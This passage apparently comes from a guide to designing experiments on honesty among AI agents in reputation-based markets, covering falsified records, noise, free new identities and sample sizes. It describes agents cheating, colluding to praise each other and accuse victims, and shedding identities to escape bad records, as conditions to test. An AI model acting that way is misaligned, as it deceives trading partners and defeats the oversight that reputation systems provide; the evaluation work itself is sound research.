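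| False record | Another agent's record, chosen at random | The response to good and bad marks, and honesty once agents know the marks are random | Partners respond to the marks until they learn that they are random, and honesty then falls |
| Free new identities | A true record that an agent can abandon at any time | How many cheats change names, and how others treat newcomers | More cheating, which a sufficient fee for new names reverses |

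Tests need a condition without a record because some models cooperate anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the gossip experiment, GPT-4o mini cooperated 91% of the time without messages and 95% with them. Someone who tested it only with a record would have credited the record for cooperation that mostly occurs without one.

The false record needs two versions. In the first, the keeper secretly swaps the records before each deal. An agent then sometimes appears with a good record and sometimes with a bad one, whatever it has done, so any difference in how partners treat it must come from the record. The eBay experiment worked similarly, with one dealer selling under two names. In the second version, the keeper tells everybody that the records are random. Honesty then no longer leads to better treatment, so agents that had been honest to protect their reputations should begin to cheat.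 If agents remain honest, the cause is probably their training or the wording of the prompt.

A third kind of falsehood worth testing is collusion, in which two agents cheat everyone else, praise each other and accuse their victims. The designer should compare their earnings with those of honest agents, because the average level of honesty could stay high while the liars earned more than everybody else. In a real market, their owners would then create more of them.

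Noise weakens the link between an agent's conduct and its record. If the keeper reverses a share e of entries, cheating raises the chance of a bad mark by only 1 − 2e. By a rough calculation, the smallest G that makes honesty worthwhile rises from 0.26 to 0.32 when 10% of entries are wrong and to 0.43 when 20% are. If honesty collapses when only 5% are wrong, agents are probably also marking each other down for punishing cheats. The designer can check this by following a single false mark and counting how many further bad marks it causes.

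When new identities are free, the test should compare how partners treat a newcomer and an agent with a long honest record who are looking for partners at the same time. If partners treat them equally well, cheats can start again without losing anything. If they treat newcomers better, as CoopEval's results might suggest, even honest agents have a reason to abandon their records. The designer can then add a fee for new identities and raise it until cheats stop changing names. The fee at which they stop shows how much agents value a new start, including any benefit that the theory leaves out.

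The number of populations matters more than the number of decisions, because agents in the same population influence each other. Suppose the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in honesty between two conditions. If honesty typically varies by 20 points between populations, each condition needs about 16 populations. If populations tend to be either almost entirely honest or almost entirely dishonest, the variation is closer to 50 points and each condition needs about 100. CoopEval repeated each combination three times, which Tewolde and colleagues considered enough for overall patterns but not necessarily for any single combination.

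Two more checks are easy to run. The first is a stag hunt, in which agents that can read the record should coordinate easily, so failure suggests that the format is confusing rather than that incentives are weak. The second is to tell agents that the current round is the last, which should make them less honest if concern for their reputations had kept them honest. The designer should repeat the whole plan whenever a widely used model changes, since o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick behaved almost identically with written messages but very differently once donors could speak for themselves.
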